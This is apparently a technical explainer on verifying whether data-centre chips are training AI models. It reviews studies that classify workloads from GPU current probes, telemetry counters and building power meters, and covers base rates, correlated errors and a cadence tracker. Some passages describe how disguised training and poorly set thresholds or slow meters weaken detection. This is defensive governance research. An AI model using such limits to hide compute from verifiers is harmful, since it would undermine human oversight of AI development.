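Gargiulo and Kulp measured a chip from outside, so they didn't have to rely on counters that an operator's software could falsify. They clamped a Rogowski coil, which senses the magnetic field of a changing current, around the power cables of a single H200. They recorded 930 five-second traces of ordinary work at about 10 million samples per second. Of these, 680 came from 17 language models and 250 from 25 non-AI workloads.

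They recorded each model during inference and during three kinds of training: full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights of an existing model; low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights; and gradient accumulation over several microbatches.

Gargiulo and Kulp ran inference only as large forward passes over prompts, as in prefill, with no decode. For each model, they used the same batch size as in training. This made the test harder in one respect, because the classifier could not identify inference just from the lighter load of decode. It still sorted traces from models it had not been trained on into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, compared with 55% for always answering "training".

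The optimiser update was the clearest sign of training. Frequencies above 20 kilohertz contributed about 0.4% of the signal's power during forward passes, backward passes and inference, but 1.5% during updates. The phases differed most clearly below 200 hertz, so a cheaper sensor might be enough. Accuracy stayed between 92% and 97% when Gargiulo and Kulp reduced the sampling rate by a factor of up to 256.

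### Checking a chip against a declaration

Both classifiers learn from labelled examples of training, but Kimpson tested a detector that doesn't need them. The operator declares what a chip will run, the verifier records those workloads on that chip, and the detector later flags any activity that looks different.

The detector is an isolation forest. Each of its trees separates the recordings by repeatedly choosing a random feature and splitting them at a random value. An unusual recording tends to end up alone after only a few splits, which gives it a high score. Kimpson fitted 500 trees to 680 five-second windows from an H200 that was idle or running decode or prefill with a small, 168-million-weight language model.

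Kimpson then set the threshold on separate recordings of decode and idle time, so that 5% of the windows in those recordings scored above it. The monitor raises an alarm only when three of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold, and ends it after five normal windows in a row.

With complete recordings of the declared work, the detector flagged every window of undisguised training. On the test day it raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but this rate mostly reflects idle time. The chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours, ran decode for less than half an hour, and ran no prefill. The detector raised no false alarms during decode, but with so little data, Kimpson's 95% upper bound on the true rate during decode is 6.3 per hour.

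An alarm from this detector indicates undeclared work, which includes much more than training. The detector was in alarm for 99.8% of the non-AI work that Kimpson's labelled classifier did not flag. Training and non-AI work scored in the same range, so the score does not help to tell them apart. When Kimpson left prefill, an ordinary part of inference, out of the reference recordings, the detector flagged all of it.

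An alarm also does not prove that a model has learned anything, as the run with discarded updates showed. Under a rule about training, an alarm would therefore justify an inspection but would not establish a violation. Kimpson compares it to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which inspectors must investigate but which may have an innocent explanation.

The method depends on good reference recordings. In one experiment, with a reference taken from about four minutes of decode, it flagged 29% of decode windows recorded on other days. A verifier therefore has to record each workload over several sessions. Kimpson did not test how much more work this takes when an operator serves many models.

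Some recording mistakes are hard to notice. In one test, Kimpson fitted the detector to decode alone but set the threshold with both decode and idle recordings. Idle time scored as so unusual that the threshold rose far too high. The detector flagged only 0.17% of ordinary training windows, and it raised no alarm on the declared work to alert the verifier to the mistake. A verifier can catch this mistake by running known training on the chip and checking that the detector flags it.

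*Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* reports the reverse approach. Its detector was built only from power readings of a single GPU training Llama models, and it measured how closely other recordings resembled them. Training runs of Qwen, another family of language models, were close to the Llama readings. Inference and the training of ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, were further away, and the training of BERT, an older language model, fell near the boundary. A match is more specific than an undeclared-work alarm, but the detector could miss training that differs from its examples, as it would ResNet-50 training.

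### The same prefill, two verdicts

Kimpson also tested how well Gargiulo and Kulp's method transfers to recordings from another project. They had published two versions of their classifier, one fitted to ordinary recordings only and one that had also learned from disguised training. Kimpson refitted both from their data and applied them to recordings of the 168-million-weight model, made on the same type of chip:

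| Recording | Flagged as training by the version fitted to ordinary work | Flagged as training by the version also fitted to disguised training |
|---|---|---|
| Undisguised training | 100% | 100% |
| Decode | 0% | 0% |
| Prefill | 2.4% | 100% |

Much of this is encouraging. Both versions correctly classified all the training windows, although the model was at least 24 times smaller than any in their training data. Neither misclassified decode as training, even though the inference examples in that data contained no decode.

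Prefill is harder to classify because it closely resembles the forward pass of training. The classifiers were trained on plenty of prefill from larger models, but one still labelled every prefill window as training. That version was also trained on disguised examples, which probably led it to count more inference-like activity as training.

For a verifier trying to distinguish training from prefill, a "training" verdict from the first version has a likelihood ratio of about 42 (100 ÷ 2.4). The same verdict from the second has a ratio of 1, so it doesn't help the verifier distinguish them. According to Kimpson, the verifier could not have known from either fit which result to expect.

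The test has weaknesses: all the prefill came from one recording of one model, the sensors' sampling rates and filters differed, and the refitted classifier reached only 91% on Gargiulo and Kulp's own data, compared with the 97% they reported. But another of Kimpson's classifiers, trained on 300 new recordings made to the same design, also flagged all the prefill. A version whose training data included this prefill flagged only 4% of it. The classifier may therefore need examples of an operator's own prefill before a verifier can trust it on that prefill.

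This also limits what one can infer from Rahman and Tajdari's 3.06% false-positive rate, which is an average over all their inference and non-AI work. The rate could be much higher or lower in a data centre that runs prefill on dedicated chips, depending on how the classifier handles prefill.

### Traces of neighbouring chips

Classifiers detect less training when an operator deliberately disguises it, and in the worst cases they detect less than half. Rahman and Tajdari found an exception: when training ran on several GPUs in one server, their classifier detected at least 99.6% of it, even if it had not seen that type of run before. Each verdict used readings from only one GPU, which suggests that a chip's telemetry contains some trace of neighbouring chips. That would make single-chip readings more useful than they first appear.

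The source of that trace is unclear. Rahman and Tajdari credit NVLink traffic, and write that the classifier learned to recognise the collective operations that gather weights and sum gradients. But none of the nine counters they list measures NVLink. They recorded only PCIe traffic, and PCIe and NVLink have separate entries in *GPM Enums*, NVIDIA's list of metrics that its GPUs can report. Rahman and Tajdari also name NVLink throughput as a signal that a fuller monitoring system could add. As they describe the classifier, it could have detected NVLink traffic only through side effects on other readings.

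Power readings could show such side effects. *Operating Multi-Node Full Fine-Tuning on NVIDIA B300* (2026), a field report on training with up to 16 chips, sums up the experience as "utilization lies, power tells the truth". One utilisation metric that NVIDIA lists is the share of time in which any program was active. If a chip reaches a collective operation before its neighbours, its communication program stays active while it waits, so the chip seems busy by that metric even though its power drops, as in Meta's run. A delay on one chip can therefore appear in the power readings of another.

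A small experiment also suggests that power readings may already provide much of the information that traffic readings would add. *flop around and find out llm training workload size*, a forum post, describes estimating the number of operations in training runs on two V100 chips joined by NVLink. Across 88 model configurations, the median error was 15.1% whether or not the estimate used NVLink traffic, and 12.9% when power was the only input. This is only indirect evidence about classification, because every run was training and the method summed the power of both chips.

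Some of the 99.6% may also be due to similarity between the test runs and the examples the classifier learned from. Rahman and Tajdari tested four closely related types of multi-GPU run. When they held one type out, the classifier still learned from the other three, so the held-out type was not entirely unfamiliar.

PCIe counters might reveal more in a run that spans several servers. Network cards usually connect to GPUs over PCIe, so gradients sent to another server would cross the link these counters measure. Rahman and Tajdari expect large-scale training to remain distinctive because of its heavy communication, but all their runs stayed within one server. Serving a large model across servers also creates PCIe traffic, and the counters record neither where that traffic goes nor what it is for.

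### How far the test recordings are from a frontier run

The three main studies differ in what they recorded, but all of them are small compared with a frontier run:

| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp | Kimpson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips per run | 1 to 8, in one server | 1 | 1 |
| Largest model trained | 70 billion weights | 21 billion | 168 million |
| Types of inference | Language, image and speech models | Prefill only | Decode and prefill of one model |
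| Length of recordings | Under 3 minutes on average | 5 seconds | About 23 minutes on average |

In the two current-probe studies, a single chip held the whole model and ran every part of the training step. Two of Gargiulo and Kulp's models were mixtures of experts, but all their experts were on the same chip, so the recordings lack the dispatch and combine traffic of an expert shard. They also lack the waiting periods of a pipeline stage, because there were no other stages to wait for.

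Gargiulo and Kulp reduced the number of microbatches for three models so that every training trace would include a complete optimiser update. Those models' cycles then took only 1.1 to 1.2 seconds. Kimpson similarly excluded windows with only part of an optimiser step from the detection rates.

Five-second recordings of a large run would often miss the update. About four in five would contain one if each step took roughly 6 seconds, as in Meta's Llama 3 405B run, but only 10% to 17% would if each step took 30 to 50 seconds, as in SK Telecom's run. A verifier could solve this by recording for longer, but in Meta's layout the update would still last only a fraction of a millisecond on each chip.

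Rahman and Tajdari came closer to frontier conditions. Their corpus includes 152 runs that sharded models of 7 to 70 billion weights across chips. If eight chips share the work equally, each updates between 0.9 and 8.8 billion weights per step. Each chip in Meta's run updated about 25 million, 35 to 350 times fewer. The difference probably matters less for this classifier than for a current probe, because counters that are read once per second would rarely isolate an update anyway. But the corpus does not show how the readings change when engineers also divide the layers among many servers.

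Another limitation is that the average run lasted less than three minutes, so start-up made up a sizeable part of the recording. Some of the classifier's features describe how memory use changes in the first 30 seconds. A verifier who begins to monitor a chip halfway through a three-month run would not see that period, and the published scores do not measure how much accuracy would drop.

Inference in data centres is also more varied than in Rahman and Tajdari's corpus. They list serving many users at once as a gap, along with data processing and predictive analytics. The largest model in their inference runs had 671 billion weights, nearly ten times as many as the largest they trained, so a classifier could partly have learned to associate very large models with inference. In the final round, they added inference runs with models matched in size to those in training, which makes this shortcut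 less useful.

None of these studies isolated a pipeline stage or an expert shard from a frontier run. Kimpson, writing in late November 2026, still lists training across many GPUs and servers as untested. The most informative experiment would record the same part of a large model on the same type of chip, first during training and then during high-volume prefill. The 97% to 98% scores are good evidence about whole models on one chip or one server, but they don't show whether a classifier could tell those two recordings apart.

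Other recent work addresses different problems. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, give a GPU computational puzzles and time its answers. Slow answers suggest that the chip is busy with other work, even if the verifier cannot trust the chip's counters, but they don't show whether that work is training. Manifund's *adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, a funding page for Rahman's next project, describes a rig with external sensors for heat, sound, magnetic fields and current, which could make the readings harder to fake. The rig has six RTX 3090 gaming cards, too few to reproduce the layout of a frontier training run.

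## Why can single-chip verdicts not simply be added up?

Weak verdicts from many chips add up to strong evidence only if their errors are largely independent. Opinion polls rely on the same condition to estimate an election result from a few thousand voters' answers, each of which is weak evidence alone. Chips that run the same software tend to produce the same errors, so even 100,000 verdicts from a data centre with 100,000 chips may not add up to a strong signal. Adding up verdicts also discards the chips' timing relative to one another, which a verifier needs in order to tell one large run from many small ones.

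### Base rates

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier flagged 98.9% of training windows and 3.06% of other windows. At that 3.06% rate, it would flag about 3,060 chips in every 30-second window in a data centre with 100,000 chips, none of them training.

Now suppose that 100 of the 100,000 chips are training, or 1 in 1,000. The classifier flags 99 of them, along with about 3,057 of the other 99,900. Only 99 of the 3,156 flags are correct, or 3.1%. A flag therefore makes training about thirty times more probable, but it is still almost certainly a false alarm. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 999 by the likelihood ratio of 32 gives the same result, odds of about 1 to 31.

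This result depends on the verifier's initial estimate of how likely a chip is to be training. If the verifier already has reason to think that 1 chip in 10 is training, the same flag raises the probability to 78%. The classifier outputs a probability of training, so the verifier can also raise the threshold for flagging a chip. If 1 chip in 1,000 is training, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%, a thirtieth of the measured rate, for half of all flags to be correct, and that assumes no loss of detection. A stricter threshold usually misses more training.

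### What independence would buy

Suppose the verifier knows that three chips are working on the same job, so either all three are training or none is. If their errors are independent, the likelihood ratios multiply. Three flags then give a ratio of about 34,000, which raises the probability of training from 0.1% to 97%. If their errors are perfectly correlated, the second and third flags add no information, and the probability stays at 3%, the same as after one flag.

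If errors were independent across chips, counting flags could also reveal training. Among 10,000 chips that are not training, the expected number of false flags is 306, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.0306 × 0.9694) ≈ 17. If 100 of those chips started training, the expected total would rise to about 402, more than five standard deviations higher. The verifier would not know which chips were training but could be confident that some were.

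However, many chips can be falsely flagged for the same reason. One published classifier flagged all of Kimpson's prefill windows as training, while a second version flagged 2.4%. If an operator ran that prefill job on 10,000 chips, the second version would probably flag around 240 of them, and the first would probably flag nearly all of them, repeating the same mistake about the workload each time.

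Errors can also cluster in time. Kimpson's detector flagged 9% of idle windows from the day used to set its threshold, but only 0.1% from the day before. Kimpson recorded only one chip, so it is unclear whether other chips would have changed in the same way. If they had, the number of false flags among 10,000 idle chips would have risen from about 10 to about 900 from one day to the next.

Watching for longer does not necessarily solve the problem, because successive windows usually contain the same workload and may even share data. Kimpson's monitor starts a new five-second window every second, so neighbouring windows have four seconds of readings in common.

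*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* shows what a verifier can gain by combining independent evidence. Its test converts each five-minute window into a measure of evidence, multiplies these measures over a day, and raises an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000. The test raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days of permitted work, consistent with the intended rate of 1 in 1,000. That rate is guaranteed only if the windows are independent when no undeclared run is present. According to the paper, a background load lasting for weeks could make false alarms at a real facility more correlated.

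### The effective number of verdicts

The correlation between two chips' verdicts, r, is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always agree. The verifier should estimate r from chips known not to be training, so that the true answer is the same for all of them. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) explains, using repeated judgements by language models, that pooling cases with different true answers makes an accurate classifier's errors appear highly correlated simply because it is usually right.

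Suppose a classifier flags each of N innocent chips with probability p, and every pair of verdicts has correlation r. Each verdict has variance p(1 − p), and each pair has covariance r × p(1 − p). *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds these up to get the variance of the average verdict, which here is the fraction of chips that the classifier flags:

p(1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1)r] ÷ N.

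For independent verdicts, the variance would be p(1 − p) divided by their number. The effective number of verdicts is the number of independent ones that would give the same variance:

effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)r).

With N = 10,000 and r = 0.1, this is 10,000 ÷ 1,000.9, or about 10. More chips would hardly help, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, as *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) notes:

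| Correlation r | Effective number from 10,000 chips | Effective number from 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.001 | 909 | 990 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The single-chip studies do not report the correlation r between chips, so 0.1 is only an illustration. But even a correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to notice in a small test, makes 100,000 verdicts worth only 100 independent ones. At r = 0.1, the standard deviation of false flags among 10,000 innocent chips grows from 17 to about 545. The 96 extra flags from 100 training chips would be indistinguishable from that variation.

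The formula for the effective number of verdicts comes from survey research, and *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to work by Kish in 1965. Surveys often sample people in clusters, and people in the same cluster tend to give similar answers. In a data centre, the natural cluster is the job. If 10,000 chips are running 20 jobs of 500 chips each, and all the chips in a job err together, the verifier has only 20 independent verdicts. If the correlation is 0.5 within each job and zero between jobs, the effective number of verdicts is 10,000 ÷ (1 + 499 × 0.5), or about 40.

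An effective number of ten does not justify multiplying ten likelihood ratios, because the formula only matches variances. The effective number also depends on what is being estimated. In an example from *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026), the same 1,000 data points were worth about 217 independent ones for estimating the median and 621 for estimating the 95th percentile.

*The Phases of Hierarchy* gives a simple model in which all voters copy a single vote with probability r and otherwise vote independently. Suppose 10,000 chips on one job behave this way, with r = 0.1. If the job is innocent, the classifier flags all 10,000 with probability 0.1 × 3.06% = 0.306%. If the job is training, the probability is 0.1 × 98.9% = 9.89%. The likelihood ratio is again 32, so 10,000 unanimous flags are no stronger evidence than one. About 110 scattered misses would make the evidence far stronger, because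 they would show that the verdicts were not copies.

### Two chips in step

Even if every chip's verdict were correct, adding them up would not show how many training runs there were, because all 16,384 chips in the earlier example would count as "training" whether they shared one large run or were split across sixteen small ones.

Single-chip verdicts leave out whether the chips change power in step. Suppose two chips each alternate between three seconds at high power and three at low. If they share a training run, one coin toss decides whether both start high or both start low, so they are always in step. If they belong to separate runs, each chip has its own coin toss, so they may be out of step.

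| Starting power | Probability if they share a run | Probability if they do not |
|---|---|---|
| Both high | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Both low | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| One high, one low | 0 | 1/2 |

Each chip's record by itself is equally likely to start high or low, and then it alternates, whether or not the chips share a run. So the likelihood ratio from one chip's record is exactly 1, and a better sensor or a longer recording can't change that.

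With both records, the verifier can rule out a shared run if the chips are out of step. If they are in step, the likelihood ratio for a shared run is 1 ÷ ½ = 2. Each further chip in step doubles the ratio, so eleven chips give 1,024. More precise timing also raises it. If a cycle could start at any of 60 distinguishable moments, two matching chips would give a ratio of 60. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) reports that the power of whole sites also follows a common cadence when they share a training job.

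Counting verdicts loses this evidence, because a classifier that recognises the alternation will label both chips "training" in either case.

Somewhat longer summaries have a similar weakness. *Neyman-Pearson Test for Zero-Rate Multiterminal Hypothesis Testing* (Watanabe, 2016) restates a general result about two observers who record a long series of paired readings. Each observer condenses their record into a summary whose length becomes negligible compared with the record's as the record grows. If each record on its own has the same distribution under both hypotheses, the probability of error cannot fall exponentially as the records get longer, though it can for someone who holds both full records.

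Suppose two chips each draw either high or low power at random each second, and their levels match 90% of the time if they share a run and 50% of the time if they do not. If they do share a run, comparing their full records gives an average of 0.53 bits of evidence per second, where each bit doubles the odds that they share one. Twenty seconds of records would typically give a likelihood ratio above 1,000.

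The evidence shrinks gradually as records are compressed from full detail to a negligible summary. *Distributed Hypothesis Testing Against Dependence* (Wu and Watanabe, 2026) quotes a formula by Ahlswede and Csiszár for a receiver who has one full record and a compressed version of the other. In this example, when the compressed record uses half a bit per second, the formula gives 0.30 bits of evidence per second, a little over half of what the full records provide.

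### How much the second record can add

Information theory provides a general rule. Let P be the probability distribution of the records if the chips share a run, and Q the distribution if they do not. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(P‖Q), is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio when P is true, so it measures how much evidence the records provide on average. For records X and Y from two chips, lecture notes from IISc, the Indian Institute of Science, derive the chain rule:

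D(P for X and Y ‖ Q for X and Y) = D(P for X ‖ Q for X) + average D(P for Y given X ‖ Q for Y given X).

The first term on the right is the evidence in X alone, and the second is what Y adds once X is known. Neither can be negative, so both records together contain at least as much information as either one. Notes from MIT OpenCourseWare call this property monotonicity. Each further chip adds another term of the same kind.

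The two sides are equal only when Y adds no evidence beyond X, meaning that Y, given X, has the same distribution under both hypotheses. This would happen if Y were a copy of X. For the two alternating chips, the first term is zero and the second is one bit, which matches the likelihood ratio of 2.

The rule also shows why correlation can either weaken or strengthen the evidence. According to the course notes *Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, if the records are independent under Q, the joint evidence is at least the sum of the evidence in each record, and it exceeds that sum if the records are dependent under P. This is the case for chips that move in step only when they share a run. If the records are also correlated under Q, the joint evidence can be less than the sum. For example, three chips whose verdicts always agree, whether or not the chips are training, provide only as much evidence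 as one.

### Chips that wait for one another

The two-chip example understates how informative a single record would be in practice, because real chips in a training run pause at each step until the slowest one catches up.

Pauses for communication between chips can be easy to see in power telemetry. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* models large runs from published measurements, and in that model power falls by about 30% during communication. When the paper measured training on a single A100, the training cadence changed the chip's power by only a few watts out of about 370, because a lone chip has no communication phase. Deep, regular dips are therefore some evidence that a chip is training with others.

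The first term of the chain rule is therefore greater than zero for the question of whether a chip is training as part of a group. But a pause does not show which other chips the chip was waiting for, or how many. In the sixteen smaller runs, each chip would also wait for its peers, and for nearly as long. Pauses are probably somewhat longer in larger groups, since the slowest of many chips tends to be slower than the slowest of a few. But as with gradient traffic, that difference helps only a verifier who already knows the run's design.

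Comparing records from different chips makes these pauses much more informative. Suppose a fault on one chip delays a training step by 0.3 seconds. In any single record, this is one slow step among thousands. If the same delay appears at the same moment on all 16,384 chips, they are probably working on one run. If it appears on only 1,024 of them, that would suggest those chips are working on one of the sixteen smaller runs.

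## What becomes visible only when many chips are measured together?

A power meter on a whole building can reveal a large training run more clearly than a sensor on one chip inside it. Chips that share a run pause at the same moments, so their dips in power add up, while the fluctuations of unrelated chips mostly cancel out. Meters in different parts of the building can also show how many chips pause together, and network records can show which chips exchange data. Without such information, a verifier cannot tell how large a run is.

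### How power swings add up

Suppose the power draw of each of *N* chips rises and falls by *a* watts in a regular cycle. If all the cycles are in step, the building's total draw rises and falls by *N* × *a* watts.

If each chip starts its cycle at a random moment, some chips rise while others fall. To find the typical total, picture each chip's cycle as an arrow of length a, whose direction shows where the chip is in its cycle. Laying the arrows end to end gives the combined swing. Its squared length is

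N × a² + 2a² × (the sum, over every pair of chips, of the cosine of the angle between their arrows).

For random directions, the cosines average zero. The average squared length is therefore N × a², and the typical swing is √N × a.

The H100 is rated at 700 watts, so a 30% drop is 210 watts. If 10,000 chips drop at the same time, their total power swings by 2.1 megawatts, or 30% of their combined rated power. If they drop independently, the total typically swings by only the square root of 10,000 times 210 watts, which is 21 kilowatts, or 0.3%.

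In practice, chips on the same job tend to move together even when separate jobs do not. If N chips belong to g independent jobs of equal size, each job swings by (N ÷ g) × a. The jobs then combine by the square-root rule, which gives a typical total of

(N ÷ g) × a × √g = N × a ÷ √g.

For 16,384 chips, the number in Meta's Llama 3 405B run, a swing of 210 watts per chip produces these totals:

| Work on the 16,384 chips | Independent groups | Chips per group | Typical total swing |
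|---|---|---|---|
| One training run | 1 | 16,384 | 3.4 megawatts |
| Sixteen training runs | 16 | 1,024 | 0.86 megawatts |
| 128 copies of a model serving users | 128 | 128 | 0.30 megawatts |
| An unrelated job on every chip | 16,384 | 1 | 0.03 megawatts |

A single chip's telemetry looks nearly the same whether the building is running one large job or sixteen small ones, but in this example the swing in the building's total power is four times larger for the one large job. To use that difference, the verifier needs a rough idea of how far each chip's power drops, because sixteen jobs with deep dips could produce the same total swing as one job with shallow dips.

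The number of cadences is another clue, because sixteen separate runs are unlikely to keep exactly the same pace and their combined power would contain several slightly different cadences. If each run keeps a steady pace, with steps of around 6 seconds, a five-minute recording can separate cadences that differ by 0.12 seconds per step (about 0.003 cycles per second). An hour's recording could separate cadences that differ by about a hundredth of a second per step.

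The square-root rule assumes that separate jobs stay independent. *Do Co-Located AI Training Jobs Synchronize?* (Le Roux Tardif, 2026) examines whether jobs that share a power limit could synchronise. When a building's total draw is too high, the power controller slows chips that are computing but has little effect on chips that are waiting for data, so each job's pace depends on what the other jobs are doing. In the paper's model, a fast controller pushes the jobs' cycles apart. A controller that reacts more than half a training step late (1 to 3 seconds for steps of 2 to 6 seconds) can synchronise them, and the total swing then grows in proportion to the number of jobs. Jobs with different step times are harder to synchronise. The paper relies on mathematics and simulation rather than data-centre measurements, so it identifies a possible exception to the rule but not how often it occurs.

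Power swings from chips in the same run can add up even if the chips are not perfectly aligned. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a Meta data centre, the power peaks of chips in synchronous training are milliseconds apart. If these timing errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds, the combined swing would lose only 0.2% of its size at one cycle per second, but more than half at 20 cycles per second.

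A building's meter preserves the slow cadence that the chips share but blurs faster details. In Meta's 405B layout, sharding cuts each chip's optimiser update to about 0.2 milliseconds, far too short to stand out in the total. That update was the best clue on a single chip, but a verifier measuring many chips together has to rely on the shared cadence instead.

### Tracking a cadence that drifts

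In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham present a method for finding this cadence in a building's power. On the single A100 they measured, the cadence changed the power by only about 0.4%, compared with about 30% in their cluster model. Even if 10,000 A100s working separately happened to stay in step, their swings would add up to only about 15 kilowatts.

Real training runs speed up and slow down, which makes their cadence harder to find. An overheated chip or a congested network link can slow a whole run by tens of percent for tens of seconds to hours. A test for a strong oscillation at one fixed frequency then fails because the oscillation has spread over many frequencies.

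Kimpson, Baker and Graham adapted a line tracker from passive sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy, where researchers also look for faint tones that change pitch. It works as follows:

1. The meter takes 20 readings per second for five minutes, and the software subtracts their average.
2. The software cuts the recording into 36 frames of 16 seconds, each overlapping the next by half. In each frame, it measures the strength of the oscillation at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 hertz (Hz), or cycles per second.
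3. It divides each strength by the median for that frame and takes the natural logarithm. A frequency of typical strength scores 0, and one that is 20 times stronger scores 3. This prevents a general rise in power from looking like a cadence.
4. It picks one frequency from each frame to form a path. The path earns the score of every frequency it passes through and loses one point whenever it moves to a neighbouring frequency, two points if it moves two places, and so on. The software divides the result by the number of frames.
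5. It declares training if the best path's score exceeds a threshold, set so that 1% of simulated recordings without a large training run exceed it.

With 23 choices in each of 36 frames, there are about 10⁴⁹ possible paths. The software avoids checking them all by using the Viterbi algorithm, which goes through the frames in order and keeps only the best path ending at each of the 23 frequencies.

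The penalty for changing frequency separates a drifting cadence from noise. A training run produces a strong oscillation whose frequency moves gradually, so a path can follow it with little penalty. Inference sometimes produces strong oscillations too, but they appear at scattered frequencies, and the penalty cancels most of what a path gains by jumping between them. In one example, the best path through an inference recording scored 0.73, below the threshold of about 0.91.

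On 200 simulated recordings of each kind, the tracker detected every training run whose cadence typically drifted by up to 0.4 Hz, 99% at a drift of 0.8 Hz, and 96% at 1.5 Hz. The better of two fixed-frequency tests detected 98% of runs with a steady cadence, but only 59% at a drift of 0.1 Hz and 23% at 0.4 Hz. Because the tracker detected at least 96% of runs with a 1% false alarm rate, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of about 96 or more.

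Every simulated building also ran four small training jobs and four fine-tuning jobs in the background, which together accounted for a tenth of the peak power. The other nine tenths went to either one large training run or inference, so the tracker had to detect the large run rather than just any training. When the simulated operator disguised its training, detection fell to as little as 27% for a single five-minute recording, but the method still flagged at least 87% of such runs within a day.

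The meter has to take at least two readings per second and average each over no more than half a second. With one reading per second, detection fell to 33%. It fell to 32% when each reading was a one-second average, because that average covers both the high and the low part of a one-second cycle. Existing equipment may not meet these requirements. Ardestani and colleagues report that the racks' power supplies in Meta's data centre average their readings over one second, and that the monitoring system collects them only every few seconds.

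All the recordings were simulated. The model of training power comes from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) and is based on published research because measurements from the newest data centres were not public. Kimpson, Baker and Graham wrote the inference model themselves and have not checked it against recorded data. They made the test harder than reality in one respect by treating all inference as a single serving job. In a real building, many copies of a model would serve users independently, and their fluctuations would partly cancel.

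The search band is a more serious limitation for large runs because it starts at 0.3 Hz, which corresponds to a training step of 3.3 seconds. Llama 3 405B had an estimated step time of about 6 seconds, or a cadence of 0.17 Hz, which the tracker would miss. SK Telecom's steps of 30 to 50 seconds are even further outside the band. Abrupt drops in power also create weaker oscillations at multiples of the cadence, and for a 6-second step some of these fall inside the band, at 0.33 and 0.5 Hz. The published tests do not show whether the tracker would find them.

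A verifier could extend the search to lower frequencies by using longer frames. A 16-second frame contains sixteen cycles of a one-second step, so a 6-second step needs a 96-second frame to contain as many. Collecting 36 half-overlapping frames of that length takes about 30 minutes. For a 50-second step, collecting the same number of frames would take about four hours, which is still short compared with a run that lasts months. Slower steps also don't require as fast a meter, since averaging power over one second reduces the amplitude of a 6-second cycle by less than 5%.

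### Power measurements from real clusters

Published measurements confirm that the power swings of individual chips add up in large runs. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025), by Choukse, Warrier and colleagues from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, presents measurements of a large training job on racks of H100 servers. Power dropped when the chips synchronised their gradients and rose when they returned to computing. These oscillations were concentrated between 0.2 and 3 Hz, a range that includes the tracker's whole band. The paper reports that such swings grow in proportion to the number of GPUs in the job and can reach tens of megawatts in a single data centre. It adds that, depending on the scale of the job, the dips can come more than once per second or only once every tens of seconds.

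Ardestani and colleagues observed the same effect at a larger scale, in a 150-megawatt data centre with about 83,000 NVIDIA GB200 chips. When a single pretraining job occupied most of the chips, their individual power swings added up to large swings in the power draw of the whole site. This matches the calculation, which predicts that the total swing grows in proportion to N when the chips are in step.

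Estimates of the depth of these swings vary widely. *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes a power supply to smooth them, puts the drop on an H100 during communication at 80%, compared with 30% in Ko and Zhu's model. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) assumes that each H100 falls from its rated power to idle, which gives a swing of 667 watts per chip after allowing for power supply losses, or 66.7 megawatts for 100,000 chips. Software may explain part of the difference, since a chip's power dips less if it computes while it communicates. The 210 watts used above is at the low end of these estimates.

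The cadence can even be visible outside the data centre. Cheerla and Yogarathnam (2026), in *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?*, review a year of grid measurements by Dominion, a utility that serves the data centres of Northern Virginia. The measurements contained a regular cycle of about 0.40 Hz, or one every 2.5 seconds. Engineers first mistook it for a grid stability problem, but it turned out to come from computing workloads. The tracker's main simulations assume that the cadence passes unchanged through everything between the chips and the meter, and Dominion's data suggest that at least some cadences remain detectable on the grid. The instruments that utilities use for such measurements typically report 30 or 60 times per second, far more often than the tracker requires.

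Public recordings cover much smaller systems:

- *Characterization of high-resolution AI data center training workloads* provides data from 32 training sessions on servers with eight H100 or B200 chips, recorded more than once per second.
- *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) shows separate power traces for eight servers that trained a 70-billion-weight Llama model together. Some servers dipped on their own during busy periods, probably while they waited for results from others.
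- *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026) records individual GPUs and defines a measure of how closely the chips in a server change power together. It divides the change in the server's total GPU power by the sum of the changes on its individual chips. The result is 1 if all the chips change together and would be about 0.35 for eight independent chips, by the same square-root rule.

None of these datasets can show what a building's meter would record from thousands of chips. A proper test of the tracker would need recordings from such a meter during known training and known inference, ideally alongside readings from the chips. Kimpson, Baker and Graham plan to record training on multiple GPUs with an external meter, but in October 2026 they did not yet have the necessary hardware.

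### From the number of chips to the size of a run

A regulated threshold concerns the total operations in a training run, which a verifier can estimate as

number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × duration.

The chip model determines the peak speed, and monitoring over time gives the duration. Utilisation is harder to observe from outside, but the verifier often does not need it precisely. In a paper on network monitoring, Jiang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *LLMPrism*, state that Llama 3 405B trained on 16,384 H100s for 54 days. At the 16-bit peak of 989 trillion operations per second, that many chips could perform at most

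16,384 × 989 × 10¹² × 4.67 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 7.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

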